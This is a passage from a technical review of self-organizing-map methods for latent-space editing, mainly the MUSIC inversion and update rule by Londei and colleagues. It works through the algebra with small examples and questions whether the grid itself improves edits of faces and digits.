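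Londei, Lanzieri and Benati report that their sequences are easier to learn. They trained a small network to predict the next code and measured its perplexity, the number of equally likely options that would make prediction as hard. A uniform guess among 700 codes has a perplexity of 700, so the number of codes in use matters:

| Data | Codebook | Codes in use | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz system | Unordered | about 1,014 | 678 |
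| Lorenz system | SOM-VQ | about 727 | 617 |
| Dance | Unordered | about 625 | 719 |
| Dance | SOM-VQ | about 625 | 679 |

On the Lorenz system, the chaotic equations that Fortuin and colleagues also used, SOM-VQ had lower perplexity than the unordered codebook, but it also had far fewer codes, which makes prediction easier. The network improved on a uniform guess by 33% with the unordered codebook and by only 15% with SOM-VQ. On the dance data, both scores were worse than a uniform guess among the codes in use, so neither is good evidence that the sequence is learnable.

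A second comparison used the same network size for both methods. SOM-VQ again had lower perplexity on the Lorenz system (829 against 1,014), but the unordered codebook had much lower perplexity on the dance data (28 against 61). The table's caption, however, describes SOM-VQ as lower on both.

None of these numbers measures steering. *SOM-VQ* demonstrates steering but includes no user study or comparison with another method. An obvious comparison would be to rank the codes of an unordered codebook by their latent distance from the reference code and choose near or far ones from that list. A grid should make codes easier for a person to select, but the generator might stay near or move away from the reference just as well without one.

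### Recovering a vector from its distances

Replacing a code discards the vector's position within its cell. The method that Londei and colleagues propose in *Inverting Self-Organizing Maps* keeps it. They call the method MUSIC, short for Manifold-Aware Unified SOM Inversion and Control. It describes a latent vector z by its squared distances to all N prototypes:

aⱼ = ‖z − wⱼ‖² = ‖z‖² − 2wⱼ·z + ‖wⱼ‖²

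The awkward term is ‖z‖², which is quadratic in the unknown z. It is the same for every prototype, though, so subtracting the equation for prototype N removes it:

2(w_N − wⱼ)·z = aⱼ − a_N + ‖w_N‖² − ‖wⱼ‖²

Everything on the right is known, and z now appears only linearly. Each of the other N − 1 prototypes gives one such equation. Stacking them gives

Bz = c,

where row j of B is 2(w_N − wⱼ) and entry j of c is the right-hand side. If B has as many independent rows as the latent space has dimensions, the solution is

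z = (BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀc.

As an example, take prototypes at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and squared distances of 1.25, 1.25 and 3.25. Any prototype can serve as the reference, and (0, 0) keeps the arithmetic short. With z = (x, y), the other two prototypes give:

- For (2, 0): −4x = 1.25 − 1.25 + 0 − 4 = −4, so x = 1.
- For (0, 2): −4y = 3.25 − 1.25 + 0 − 4 = −2, so y = 0.5.

The vector is (1, 0.5). The first two distances alone fit both (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), because two circles generally cross twice. Only (1, 0.5) also fits the third distance.

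### When the inversion works

In a space of D dimensions, the method needs D + 1 prototypes that do not all lie in a flat subspace of fewer dimensions. Three prototypes at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) would fail in the plane, because a point above their line is the same distance from each prototype as its mirror image below.

This requirement makes it hard to keep the map small and readable. The latent vectors of the face autoencoder have 512 numbers, so inversion takes at least 513 prototypes. The 32-by-32 map has 1,024, but a 16-by-16 map has only 256 and could not be inverted without first reducing the number of latent dimensions. Even with enough prototypes, a grid that lay perfectly flat in latent space could not be fully inverted. It would be an ideal two-dimensional chart, but its prototypes would span only two dimensions, so the inversion would fail in all the others.

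Nearly flat arrangements of prototypes make the inversion sensitive to errors. If the third squared distance in the example is wrong by 0.1, y is wrong by 0.1/4 = 0.025. With the third prototype at (0, 0.02) instead of (0, 2), the same error would make y wrong by 0.1/0.04 = 2.5. In general, an error in c can grow by a factor of up to 1/σ_min, where σ_min is the smallest singular value of B, the smallest factor by which B scales the length of any vector.

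Londei and colleagues add random noise of standard deviation σ to each squared distance and give the bound

‖ẑ − z‖ ≤ σ√(N − 1)/σ_min,

where ẑ is the recovered vector. Since Gaussian noise has no maximum, this can only be a typical size and not a strict limit. It is also slightly too small, because the noise in the reference distance enters every equation and raises the typical error in c by a factor of √2. The dependence on σ_min is right, however, and 20,000 simulated trials followed it.

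The researchers then tested the inversion on a real map. They drew 25,000 points from a mixture of three Gaussian clouds, overlapping or separate, in ten dimensions, trained a 20-by-20 map on them and tried to recover 1,500 other points. The median error was large with fewer than ten equations. With ten equations, which use eleven prototypes including the reference, it fell to the computer's rounding error and stayed there as more equations were added.

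This is a useful check of the software, but the algebra guarantees the result. Eleven random points in general position would have worked too.

### Ten bits of grid position

The inversion uses the distances to many prototypes, whereas a person reading the map sees only a row and a column. A 32-by-32 map has 1,024 (2¹⁰) cells, so the cell index carries at most 10 bits. A decoder given only the index could at best produce one typical face for each cell.

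The computer uses the full latent vector to calculate the distances, then recovers the vector from them. For the face map, this replaces 512 numbers with 1,024 that contain the same information. It is therefore misleading to describe the inversion as turning a map position back into a face.

Distances to prototypes may still be easier to use than the original coordinates. A person can understand a request to move "closer to this face", but usually not one to "increase coordinate 217". But a prototype combines many features, so moving closer to a smiling, older, brightly lit face may change expression, age and lighting together. Even though the user knows which distance will shrink, they may not know which visible features will change.

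The distances also cannot change independently. In the three-prototype example, suppose a user lowers the third squared distance from 3.25 to 3 and leaves the other two at 1.25. Solving Bz = c gives (1, 0.5625), but the squared distance from that point to (0, 0) is 1.32, not the requested 1.25. No point in the plane has all three requested distances, so an edit has to compromise between them.

### The update rule

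MUSIC finds this compromise for one small step at a time. If z moves by Δz, the squared distance to prototype j changes by

2(z − wⱼ)·Δz + ‖Δz‖².

For a short step, the last term is small, and dropping it leaves a linear formula. Londei and colleagues then divide the prototypes into a target set T, whose distances should change, and a preserved set S, whose distances should stay roughly the same. The step minimises

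E(Δz) = (1 − γ)‖A_S Δz‖² + γ‖B_T Δz − b‖² + λ‖Δz‖².

Each row of A_S and B_T is the direction from one prototype to z, scaled to length 1, so multiplying it by Δz gives the approximate change in that distance. The three terms have different jobs:

- The preserve term penalises changes in the distances to S.
- The attract term penalises any gap between the changes in the distances to T and the requested changes b.
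- The regularize term penalises long steps.

The weight γ sets the balance between attracting and preserving, and Londei and colleagues recommend values from 0.7 to 0.95. Because E is quadratic, setting its gradient to zero gives the best step directly:

Δz = [(1 − γ)A_SᵀA_S + γB_TᵀB_T + λI]⁻¹ γB_Tᵀb

Suppose z = (1, 0.5) should move 0.1 closer to the prototype at (0, 2), while its distances to (0, 0) and (2, 0) should stay the same. With γ = 0.85 and a negligible λ, the formula gives Δz = (−0.017, 0.099). A straight step of 0.1 towards the target would be (−0.055, 0.083). Their approximate effects on the three distances are:

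| Prototype | Wanted | Straight step | MUSIC step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2), target | −0.100 | −0.100 | −0.092 |
| (0, 0), preserved | 0 | −0.012 | +0.030 |
| (2, 0), preserved | 0 | +0.087 | +0.059 |

The MUSIC step achieves 92% of the requested approach, and its total squared change in the preserved distances is 43% smaller than the straight step's. It changes the distance to (0, 0) more than the straight step does, because the formula minimises the sum of the squared changes rather than each one individually.

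The regularization term limits steps in directions that hardly affect any of the distances. Without it, a small requested change could require a very large step in such a direction. If a unit step changes the distances by a total of σ, the unregularized solution multiplies the requested change by 1/σ, and the regularized one multiplies it by σ/(σ² + λ). For λ = 0.0001, the value used on faces, regularization barely changes the factor at σ = 1 but reduces it from 1,000 to about 10 at σ = 0.001.

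After calculating a step, the program shortens it if it exceeds a set maximum, then moves z and recalculates all the directions. One recommended maximum is 2% of the distance to the current best-matching unit. If that unit is the target, z needs about 34 steps to halve the remaining distance and never reaches the target exactly.

If the prototypes meet the condition for inversion, every step changes at least one distance. Londei and colleagues sometimes write as if moving at right angles to the line between z and one prototype would also preserve the distances to the others. In the example, such a step of 0.1 around (0, 0) changes the distance to (2, 0) by about 0.08. Their supplement claims, more carefully, that the changes are typically small in high-dimensional spaces. With 512 dimensions and similar spacing between all the points, a random step of this kind would change another distance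 by about 4% of the step's length. But in a space that large, almost any random direction is nearly at right angles to a given line, with or without a map, and an edit towards a chosen face does not move in a random direction.

The update can use the grid in two ways. The preserved set S can be the prototypes in a ring around the current best-matching unit on the grid, and the row weights can depend on grid distance. If S contains all the prototypes outside T and the weights don't depend on the grid, shuffling the grid positions doesn't change any step.

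### Free, informed and cluster modes

The three modes of MUSIC differ mainly in their targets. Free mode has no target, and without an attract term, E is lowest when the point does not move (Δz = 0). The program therefore takes a step of fixed length in the direction that changes the preserved distances least, and may add random noise. At (1, 0.5), with the distances to (0, 0) and (2, 0) preserved, this direction is vertical. A vertical step of 0.1 changes each distance by about 0.045, and a horizontal one by about 0.089.

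The formula can move z off the surface of realistic inputs, although Londei and colleagues describe the step as moving along it. If the prototypes are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) and z is at (1, 0), the directions to the other prototypes are all horizontal, so the least disruptive step is vertical, off the line on which the data lie. A vertical step of 0.1 changes the distance to (0, 0) only from 1 to 1.005. The same happens on a flat sheet of prototypes in a larger space. Real maps are not perfectly flat, but free mode still favours the direction in which the prototypes are least spread out around z, and real inputs may well hardly vary in that direction. The face experiment that Londei and colleagues call free evolution does not test this rule, because it repeatedly changes the distance to a randomly chosen prototype.

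Informed mode has a single target prototype t and sets the requested change to b = −η·aₜ, where η is a fraction between 0 and 1. The step is proportional to b, so η affects only its length. Whenever the step exceeds the maximum length, the maximum alone determines how fast z moves. The step's direction depends on the weight γ and on which prototypes are preserved.

Cluster mode uses a set of targets, such as all the prototypes in a region labelled "female". The program can pull towards all of them at once, towards a random subset, or towards one randomly chosen member per step. On faces, Londei and colleagues found that pulling towards the whole cluster tended to be unstable, so they used one member at a time.

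The grid probably helps a user most in choosing the targets. On an ordered map, the user can mark a patch of similar-looking cells and use it as the target set. With an unordered codebook, the user would need labels, a search function or a separate picture of the prototypes to choose a set. Once the user has chosen the set, the update needs only the prototypes' vectors.

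## What happens at the borders between cells and at the edge of the map?

To edit a patch of similar cells, a user has to decide where the patch ends. The lines between individual cells don't help much, because they depend on where training happened to put the prototypes, but a border between groups of similar cells should reflect a real division in the data. The outer edge of the map is where the grid stops, and the data may extend beyond it.

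### Cell borders and gaps in the data

Crossing a cell border means only that a different prototype has become the nearest. Suppose the data evenly fill the range from 0 to 10, with prototypes at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The border at 4 separates the points 3.9 and 4.1, which are 0.2 apart, while 2.1 and 3.9, which are 1.8 apart, share a cell. Nothing in the data changes at 4, and a map with six evenly spaced prototypes would have no border there.

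Groups of inputs are separated by gaps, which Ultsch and Herrmann, in *The Architecture of Emergent Self-Organizing Maps to Reduce Projection Errors*, describe as regions of very low or zero data density. They distinguish two uses of the SOM. In maps with at most about 20 cells, each cell represents a cluster, so every cell border is meant to be a group border. In maps with 4,000 cells or more, each group spreads over many cells, so most cell borders lie within a group. The 1,024-cell maps of faces and digits are closer to the second use.

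Majority labels can also create borders where the data have no gap. Londei and colleagues use these labels to divide their map of handwritten digits into ten regions, although some digits, such as 4s and 9s, may blend into each other.

### The U-matrix

The usual way to look for gaps is the unified distance matrix, or U-matrix, which Ultsch and Siemon introduced in 1990. In its common form, each cell's value is the average latent distance between that cell's prototype and the prototypes of adjacent cells. When these values are plotted as heights, groups of similar prototypes form valleys and gaps form ridges.

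In a chain of six prototypes at 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10, the average distances to adjacent prototypes are 1, 1, 3.5, 3.5, 1 and 1. The ridge lies on the prototypes at 2 and 8, although each belongs to a compact group and the gap is between them. *Classification of interest rate curves using Self-Organising Maps* (2007) describes a finer version that adds a position between every two neighbours, so a 3-by-3 map becomes a 5-by-5 picture. The added position between 2 and 8 shows the full distance of 6. That method also smooths the picture, which makes it easier to read but flattens narrow ridges. Averaging each position in the expanded chain with its two neighbours would lower the peak from 6 to 4.3.

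Papers use different colours to show distance. *ASPECT* (2012), a tool for exploring spectra of stars and galaxies, shows large distances as light areas, while *Self-Organizing Maps for the Exploration and Classification of X-Ray Sources* uses green for large distances and red for small ones.

A ridge can mark a sparse group instead of a gap. If prototypes are 1 apart in one group and 5 apart in another, the whole second group looks like high ground. Counting the inputs in each cell helps to tell the difference, because a sparse group still has inputs in its cells, while a gap has few or none. The X-ray map comes with such a count. The software described in CRAN's *Visualization of Structures in High-Dimensional Data* combines the U-matrix with a measure of how many data points lie within a set radius.

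Folding causes a different error. If the grid splits one group and places its halves in distant regions, the ridge between them makes the group look like two. *Frequency Based Index Estimating the Subclusters' Connection Strength* (2017) warns that a flat grid can mislead people about the number of clusters in this way, and proposes an index to correct some of these cases.

### Prototypes in empty regions

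Vesanto and Alhoniemi (2000), in *Clustering of the Self-Organizing Map*, explain that training places "interpolating" prototypes in the gaps between clusters, which makes the clusters' borders harder to see. The cells of these prototypes contain very few inputs or none.

The batch rule shows why. In the form that Kohonen gives for a map that has settled, each prototype is

w_k = Σⱼ nⱼ · A(j, k) · x̄ⱼ / Σⱼ nⱼ · A(j, k),

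where nⱼ is the number of inputs in cell j, x̄ⱼ is their mean and A is the neighbourhood function. An empty cell has n = 0 and contributes nothing to its own prototype, so the prototype is a mixture of other cells' inputs.

Suppose a chain has three cells. The first contains 100 inputs at 0, the middle one is empty, and the last contains 100 inputs at 10. If immediate neighbours have a neighbourhood value of 0.5 and cells two steps apart have a value of 0, the middle prototype is at 5, where there are no data. The U-matrix then shows two steps of 5 instead of one gap of 10. If the first cell has 300 inputs instead of 100, the middle prototype moves to 2.5. Narrowing the neighbourhood doesn't change these positions as long as the value for immediate neighbours stays above 0, because that value cancels out of the weighted average.

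Decoding such a prototype may produce a hybrid. For the digit map, the result is easy to predict because the latent vectors are a linear transformation of the pixels. Averaging two vectors is therefore the same as averaging two images, and a prototype halfway between a 0 and a 1 looks like a faint ring with a faint stroke through it. An autoencoder's decoder is nonlinear, so a prototype between two groups of faces might decode to a convincing face, a distorted one or a blend. The convincing face may be the most misleading, because a user could take it for a common type in the data.

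A prototype in an empty cell is not close to any real input, so an edit that targets it pulls the latent vector into a gap in the data. Such edits are an exception to Londei and colleagues' argument that transformations are easy to interpret because they stay anchored to "real prototypes". Showing the number of inputs in each cell and the real input nearest to each prototype would warn the user.

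Vesanto and Alhoniemi mention using empty cells to mark cluster borders. They also suggest leaving interpolating prototypes out when a program merges similar cells into groups. If only adjacent cells can merge, the omitted cells can keep those on either side from merging. They prefer automatic grouping because a person may not select groups consistently.

Some cells are empty by chance, though. If 3,000 inputs fell at random into 1,024 equally likely cells, about 55 cells would be empty even with no gap in the data. Under Kohonen's rough guideline of 50 inputs per cell, a cell is very unlikely to be empty by chance.

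### The outer edge

Prototypes at the edge of the grid have neighbours on only one side, so updates pull them inward. In the earlier example with prototypes at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, suppose each cell's inputs count half as much for its immediate neighbours as for its own prototype. One batch update moves the first prototype to (1 + 0.5 × 3)/1.5 = 1.67, while the second stays at 3 because its neighbours pull equally in both directions. The spacing at the edge shrinks from 2 to 1.33, and the first prototype no longer represents the lowest values well. On a map ordered by age, the prototypes at the oldest edge would look younger than the inputs in their cells.

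The edge makes up a substantial part of a small map, accounting for 124 of the 1,024 positions on a 32-by-32 grid and 76 of the 400 on a 20-by-20 grid. Kiang, Kulkarni and St Louis (2001), in *Circular/wrap-around self-organizing map networks*, also say the edge gives the prototypes' random starting values too much influence.

A torus removes the edge by joining the left side of the grid to the right and the top to the bottom, so every position has the same number of neighbours. Kohonen considers this suitable for data with a simple cyclic structure. For example, a torus would fit images of a rotating object lit by a lamp that circles it independently well, since both angles return to their starting points.

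A torus distorts data that lack such cycles. For example, prototypes at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 form a chain with steps of 2. Joining its ends into a ring makes 0 and 10 neighbours, a jump of 10. Reordering the ring as 0, 4, 8, 10, 6, 2 keeps every step to 4 or less, but puts the prototypes at 4 and 6 on opposite sides. The torus therefore removes the map's edges but, for such data, either makes distant prototypes neighbours or separates close ones.

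Londei and colleagues used a torus for the digits to avoid artefacts at the edge. But handwriting has no obvious pair of cycles. Making a stroke thicker, for example, never brings back a thin one. The torus may still be a reasonable choice, but the loops on the map come from the grid and aren't evidence of loops in the data.

Wrapping doesn't make the spacing regular everywhere either. On cyclic maps, Kohonen reports similar irregularities where prototypes lie near extreme values, and concludes that the extremes of the data matter more than the edge of the grid. Ultsch and Herrmann used toroidal maps in all their experiments, so their results don't show whether wrapping helps. They found that 50-by-82 maps usually tore the data less than 64-by-64 maps, even for points spread evenly in all directions, which they could not explain.

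Placing the grid on a sphere also removes the edge. *Effects of Irregular Topology in Spherical Self-Organizing Maps* compares four grid shapes and supports spherical ones. It also finds that local irregularities in the grid do less harm than earlier work had suggested.

A torus is also awkward to display, because a flat picture of it has edges again. On a 32-column torus, columns 2 and 30 are only 4 steps apart, but they look 28 steps apart in the picture. The CRAN package draws the U-matrix four times so that the picture's edge does not cut through a group. It can then cut out an "island" in which every point appears only once.

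The edge of a map doesn't show where realistic inputs end, and joining the edges into a torus doesn't either. If the prototypes lie on a flat sheet in three-dimensional latent space, every cell extends endlessly above and below the sheet. A vector can move 100 units straight away from the sheet and stay in the same cell. An editing display should therefore show the vector's distance to its best-matching unit and compare it with the usual distance for inputs in that cell.

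### Paths through a Gaussian mixture

Londei and colleagues measured what happens at cell borders by following the paths that their editing method, MUSIC, takes through latent space. One set of tests used the 20-by-20 map of three Gaussian clouds in ten dimensions. The clouds' centres form a triangle in two dimensions, and the other eight contain only noise. Paths started in all three clouds. In informed mode, they all headed for one prototype near the centre of a cloud. In cluster mode, the target at each step was a randomly chosen prototype from one cloud.

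The table gives medians across the paths:

| Measure | Informed mode | Cluster mode |
|---|---|---|
| Transition rate (share of steps that change cell) | 0.042 | 0.383 |
| Dwell length (consecutive steps in one cell) | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Step continuity | 0.291 | 0.079 |
| Path efficiency | 0.757 | 0.291 |

Step continuity is the cosine of the angle between one step and the next, so it is 1 for steps in the same direction and 0 for a right-angle turn. Path efficiency is the straight-line distance from start to end divided by the length of the path.

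In informed mode, the paths changed cell about once in 24 steps and were about a third longer than a straight line. Step continuity was 0.291, which corresponds to a turn of about 73 degrees. Londei and colleagues write that it "remains high" in this mode, but it is high only compared with cluster mode, where it was 0.079, or about 85 degrees.

The paths turned a lot but were still fairly direct, probably because they travel almost straight to the target and then jitter around it. Two other figures support this explanation. The median stay in a cell was only 6 steps, but crossings were about 24 steps apart on average, so a few stays must have been very long. Step continuity, averaged within each stay, had a median of 0.944 across stays. Many short, straight stays on the way and one long, erratic stay at the end would produce all of these numbers. The low overall continuity would then come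 mostly from jitter after arrival rather than from turns at borders.

In cluster mode, the target changes randomly at every step, so the path would be erratic even if it never crossed a border. The random targets are enough to explain the low continuity, although Londei and colleagues describe the movement as exploration constrained by the map's topology.

Their measure of curvature is also hard to interpret. It is the angle of each turn divided by the length of the step, and its median is 34.9 in informed mode and 9.4 in cluster mode. Informed mode, which they describe as smoother, therefore has nearly four times the curvature. Shorter steps could explain this, since the turning angles would be similar if steps were about 0.04 long in informed mode and 0.16 in cluster mode. The paper states that uniformly rescaling the steps leaves the measure unchanged, but halving every step doubles it.

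### From a 0 to a 1

Londei and colleagues followed a path across the toroidal digit map from a prototype in the region of 0s to one in the region of 1s. They describe such transitions as smooth and perceptually meaningful, unlike simple interpolation between pixels.

Smoothness is weak evidence here. Because the images depend linearly on the latent vectors, any path made of small steps changes the image gradually, including a straight path, which fades out the 0 while fading in the 1. MUSIC does better only if the images in the middle of its path look like possible handwriting rather than two digits on top of each other. To test this, people or a digit classifier that also recognises non-digits could rate the middle images from both methods.

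Londei and colleagues say that MUSIC moves smoothly within cells and makes "sharp but structured reorientations" at their borders. But their plot for the path from 0 to 1 shows successive steps nearly aligned throughout, with no sharp turns at the borders. Many small turns could still add up to a large bend, since 90 turns of one degree make a right angle.

### Why a border need not cause a turn

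The update rule explains why the path can cross borders without turning. Londei and colleagues attribute the sharp turns to a change in the Jacobian, which describes how fast each squared distance changes as the latent vector z moves. The row of the Jacobian for prototype j is

Jⱼ(z) = 2(z − wⱼ).

This formula does not use the best-matching unit, so moving z slightly across a border changes each row only slightly. The same is true after scaling the rows to length 1, except exactly at a prototype, where the direction is undefined.

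The previous section's example makes this concrete. The target is the prototype at (0, 2), and the border between the cells of (0, 0) and (2, 0) is the vertical line x = 1. The table compares the direction of the MUSIC step just to the left of the border, at (0.99, 0.5), with the direction just to the right, at (1.01, 0.5):

| Preserved distances | Left of the border | Right of the border |
|---|---|---|
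| To both other prototypes | 9.5° left of vertical | 9.4° left of vertical |
| To the best-matching unit only | 27° left of vertical | 27° right of vertical |

The direction barely changes across a border between cells when the preserved set is the same on both sides, but it changes by about 54 degrees when that set depends on the best-matching unit. The turn is therefore caused by the user's choice of what to preserve, not by the border itself.

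Informed mode, as Londei and colleagues define it, preserves the distances to all the prototypes except the target. This set stays the same along the whole path, so nothing in the rule causes a sharp turn at a border. If the preserved set or the weights depend on grid distance from the best-matching unit, however, they can change suddenly at a border. The recommended limit on step length also depends on the best-matching unit, but it doesn't affect the direction of a step. Nor does it jump at the border, because the two nearest prototypes are equally far away there.

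Turns can also happen inside a cell. In one of the face experiments, the preserved set was the four prototypes nearest to z. This set stays the same when z crosses a cell border, because the nearest and second-nearest prototypes only swap places. It changes when the fourth- and fifth-nearest prototypes swap places, which can happen while z is in the middle of a cell.

Londei and colleagues define separate curvatures for steps within a cell and steps that cross a border, which could test the claim directly, but they report only the combined value for the Gaussian mixture. A fair test would keep the target and the preserved set fixed, remove the random noise, and compare turns at border crossings with turns within cells at the same step length.

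### Reading a border crossing

When an edit moves a representation from one cell to another, this shows only that a different prototype is now the nearest. The number of crossings is a poor measure of how much the representation has changed. Doubling the number of prototypes along a chain roughly doubles the crossings on the same path, and halving the step length halves the transition rate. The output can also change a lot within one large cell.

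The distance between two cells' prototypes and the number of inputs in each cell help in interpreting an edit that crosses the border between them. If the prototypes are similar and both cells contain many inputs, the edit is probably a small change within one group. Crossing a U-matrix ridge, where neighboring prototypes are far apart, into an empty cell suggests that the edit has entered a gap in the data, and the decoded image may be a hybrid.

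Comparing the grid positions of the two cells can also reveal tears in the map. At a tear, a very short step takes the latent vector to a cell on the far side of the map, so the marker on the screen jumps even though the representation has hardly changed.

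## Is it the grid that makes the edits better?

A SOM provides both a set of prototypes and their arrangement on a grid, so comparing SOM edits with edits that use neither can't show which one helped. Londei and colleagues credit the grid, and much of their evidence comes from edits of faces.

### Three comparisons on faces

The photographs came from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard research collection. Before training the 32-by-32 map, Londei and colleagues whitened the autoencoder's 512-number vectors, rotating and rescaling the coordinates so that they were uncorrelated and had equal variance. The map grouped the faces by features such as gender, skin tone, hairstyle and lighting.

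They compared their editing rule, MUSIC, with simpler methods in three experiments:

| Experiment | MUSIC | Simpler method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free evolution | Changes the distance to a random prototype at each step, while preserving the distances to the four nearest | Moves along the line through the random prototype, with steps of the same length | MUSIC's faces stay plausible, and the others become distorted |
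| Single target | Moves towards one prototype | Follows a straight line to the same prototype | Very similar |
| Cluster | Moves towards one random member of a "female" cluster at a time | Follows a straight line to the mean of the cluster | MUSIC's faces are sharper and resemble the starting face for longer |

MUSIC had no clear advantage in the single-target experiment, the only one that gives both methods the same destination. Londei and colleagues suggest that the latent space is "locally Euclidean" in that direction, so a straight line already works well. They may be right, but then neither the preserved distances nor the grid adds much to such an edit. They also call the line to the cluster mean a "stronger baseline", although it changes the destination as well as the path.

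### Random steps

In free evolution, preserving distances probably helps. Suppose that the face, the randomly chosen prototype and the four preserved ones are all equally far from the centre of the data, in directions at right angles to one another. A step directly away from the chosen prototype moves the face away from the centre by 71% of the step's length. Keeping the distances to the four preserved prototypes the same reduces this outward movement to 18%. A face that keeps moving outwards soon reaches a region without training faces, where the decoder's output is unpredictable.

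The program picks the four prototypes by their distance in latent space, so it doesn't need a grid to hold the face in place. Four nearby k-means prototypes could do the same, and so might four real faces.

The comparison may also be unfair to the simpler method. The supplement gives the direction of that method's steps as (z − w)/‖z − w‖, which always points away from the prototype w, whereas MUSIC's random changes in distance can presumably go either way. If the program used the formula as written, 100 direct steps in the example above would move the face outwards by more than 70 step lengths. Steps that went randomly towards or away from the prototypes would typically move it only about 10. Giving both methods the same random signs would remove this difference.

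### Different distances to the cluster

In the cluster experiment, Londei and colleagues measured the mean distance from the edited face to all the prototypes in the female cluster. Editing along a straight line reduced this distance from about 25 to 3, while MUSIC reduced it only to about 15. The straight-line edit also had an "identity drift" of up to about 800, while MUSIC's stayed near zero.

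MUSIC therefore made less than half as much progress towards the cluster. If all the cluster's prototypes are about 3 from their mean, the straight line reaches a mean distance of 15 after about 41% of its length. MUSIC's last face should be compared with the face at that point, because any method that stops there would probably preserve more of the original face than one that continues to the cluster.

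A longer run might have brought MUSIC closer. Its maximum step on faces was 0.1, so it needs at least 100 steps to reduce the mean distance by 10 and at least 220 to match the straight line's reduction.

Londei and colleagues attribute the blurred images from straight-line edits to averaging. These edits move toward the mean of many prototypes, whereas MUSIC follows individual prototypes and, they say, stays close to real faces. If averaging causes the blur, a straight line to a single prototype would avoid it just as well.

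But the reported distances suggest that the two destinations hardly differ. From 25 units away, prototypes that are 3 units from their mean lie only about 7 degrees from the direction of the mean. The prototypes also seem to be averages themselves. Whitening gives each coordinate a variance of 1, so if it kept all 512 coordinates, two random faces would typically be √(2 × 512) = 32 units apart. Two prototypes in the cluster would typically be only about 4 units apart, and averages of randomly chosen faces would be that close only if each combined nearly 60 faces.

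A prototype that blends so many faces would probably look blurred too. MUSIC's images may therefore be sharper mainly because its edits stopped well short of the prototypes.

### What identity drift measures

Londei and colleagues describe identity drift as "relative to initial anchors", which appears to mean the change in the face's distances to a few prototypes near its starting point. MUSIC is designed to limit such changes, so low drift confirms that the optimisation works, but it is weak evidence that a person would recognise the face.

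A face can also change completely without any drift. With four anchors in 512 dimensions, a latent vector has a mirror image on the other side of the flat subspace that contains the anchors, and each anchor is exactly as far from the mirror image as from the original. If the original is 20 units from that subspace, the two are 40 units apart, which is more than the typical distance between two random faces.

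The value of 800 is also hard to interpret. The straight path is about 25 units long, so moving along it can change the distance to any anchor by at most about 25. The measure must therefore use squared distances or add up many anchors, and either would make the gap between the methods look larger than it does in ordinary latent distance.

### A larger test on digits

Londei and colleagues also tested MUSIC on handwritten digits, with more examples and better measures. They used ten pairs of digits, such as 0 to 1 and 4 to 9, with three starting images for each pair. A classifier with 98.0% accuracy judged the images along each path. The medians were:

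| Measure | MUSIC | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Mean classifier confidence | 0.978 | 0.987 |
| Lowest confidence on the path | 0.728 | 0.615 |
| Image sharpness | 0.146 | 0.117 |
| Distance to the nearest training images | 7.11 | 5.94 |

MUSIC's least recognisable images were better than the straight line's for eight of the ten pairs. Londei and colleagues call this significant but report only the count. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time. On the path from 0 to 1, the classifier labelled the image an 8 at only one step with MUSIC but at 24 steps with the straight line. Step counts depend on step length, but a gap that large probably reflects a real difference between the two paths.

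Classifier confidence is a limited measure of quality, though. The classifier must choose one of ten digits, so it can assign high confidence to an image that is not a digit. In a test of the regularization weight λ, the lowest value gave a mean confidence of 0.9999, even though successive steps on that path pointed slightly backwards on average.

Sharpness has a similar weakness. The measure compares each pixel with its neighbours, so both clean pen strokes and speckled noise raise it. The straight line also has a built-in disadvantage, because blending two digits dims any stroke they do not share.

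On the last measure, the straight line stayed closer to real digits. The p-value is 0.002, which the test Londei and colleagues used can produce from ten pairs only if the straight line was closer in all ten. Training images are further away in low-density regions, so this result suggests that more of MUSIC's path ran through such regions. Londei and colleagues instead attribute MUSIC's greater distance to its curved path covering more of the latent space, and say that the straight line cuts through "low-density regions".

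None of these tests isolates the grid. In informed mode, with a very small λ, MUSIC's step points along

(Σⱼ uⱼuⱼᵀ)⁻¹ uₜ,

where uₜ is the direction from the latent vector to the target, and the sum runs over the directions uⱼ to the preserved prototypes. The formula does not use the grid positions. K-means prototypes that are spread around the latent vector in a similar way would produce a similar matrix, and therefore a similar edit.

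The formula may also explain why MUSIC's paths are further from the training images. In the earlier three-prototype example, the sum is 1.6 for horizontal movement and 0.4 for vertical movement, so inverting it favours vertical movement by a factor of four. In general, MUSIC favours directions with few prototypes, and real images may be rare in those directions too.

### Would unordered prototypes make the edits unstable?

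The inversion doesn't need a grid, but Londei and colleagues argue that the edits do. They write that with random or k-means prototypes, neighbouring cells would not differ gradually, and MUSIC's motion would become "unstable or chaotic".

Neither the paper nor its supplement reports an experiment with random prototypes, k-means prototypes or a shuffled grid. A brief literature search found no later replication or published criticism that fills this gap.

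One of their own face experiments gives a reason to doubt the argument. Their target sets included the female cluster, a cluster of mostly darker-skinned faces, and five prototypes chosen at random from the map. They describe the path for the random set as stable and interpretable, which suggests that the targets don't have to be neighbours on the grid. But the five prototypes came from a trained SOM, so this does not show that k-means prototypes would work equally well.

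K-means cells also have neighbours in latent space, namely the cells they share a border with. If the prototypes of two neighbouring cells are close together, crossing the border is a small change, with or without a grid. K-means only lacks a simple two-dimensional layout showing which cells are close.

The grid could still affect edits indirectly, by changing where training puts the prototypes. For example, a SOM can leave prototypes in the gaps between groups of inputs, which k-means normally doesn't do. An edit that moves a representation through these prototypes might follow a smoother path, or it might take the representation away from those of real inputs.

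De Bodt, Cottrell and colleagues also report, in *On the use of self-organizing maps to accelerate vector quantization*, that prototypes settle much faster during training when each input moves the winning prototype and its neighbours on the grid than when it moves only the winner. But after training, a program can use the prototypes without their grid positions.

The grid also gives users a picture for choosing targets, but a separate step can lay out k-means prototypes in a picture too, as in the tests by Flexer (1996). A user could select a patch of similar faces from that layout and pass the same list of targets to MUSIC.

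### Experiments that could credit the grid

A direct test would be to train a SOM and k-means on the same whitened face vectors, with 1,024 prototypes each. Both sets would include the same extra vector as the target, and the starting faces, settings and random noise would be the same, so that only the preserved prototypes differed. A third set of 1,024 real faces could test whether learned prototypes are necessary.

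A second test would keep the SOM's prototypes and shuffle only their grid positions. This would be useful for a version of the rule that Londei and colleagues propose but do not test separately, which preserves the prototypes in a ring around the best-matching unit on the grid. Shuffling cannot affect a rule that preserves all the other prototypes or the four nearest ones, because the paths are algebraically identical.

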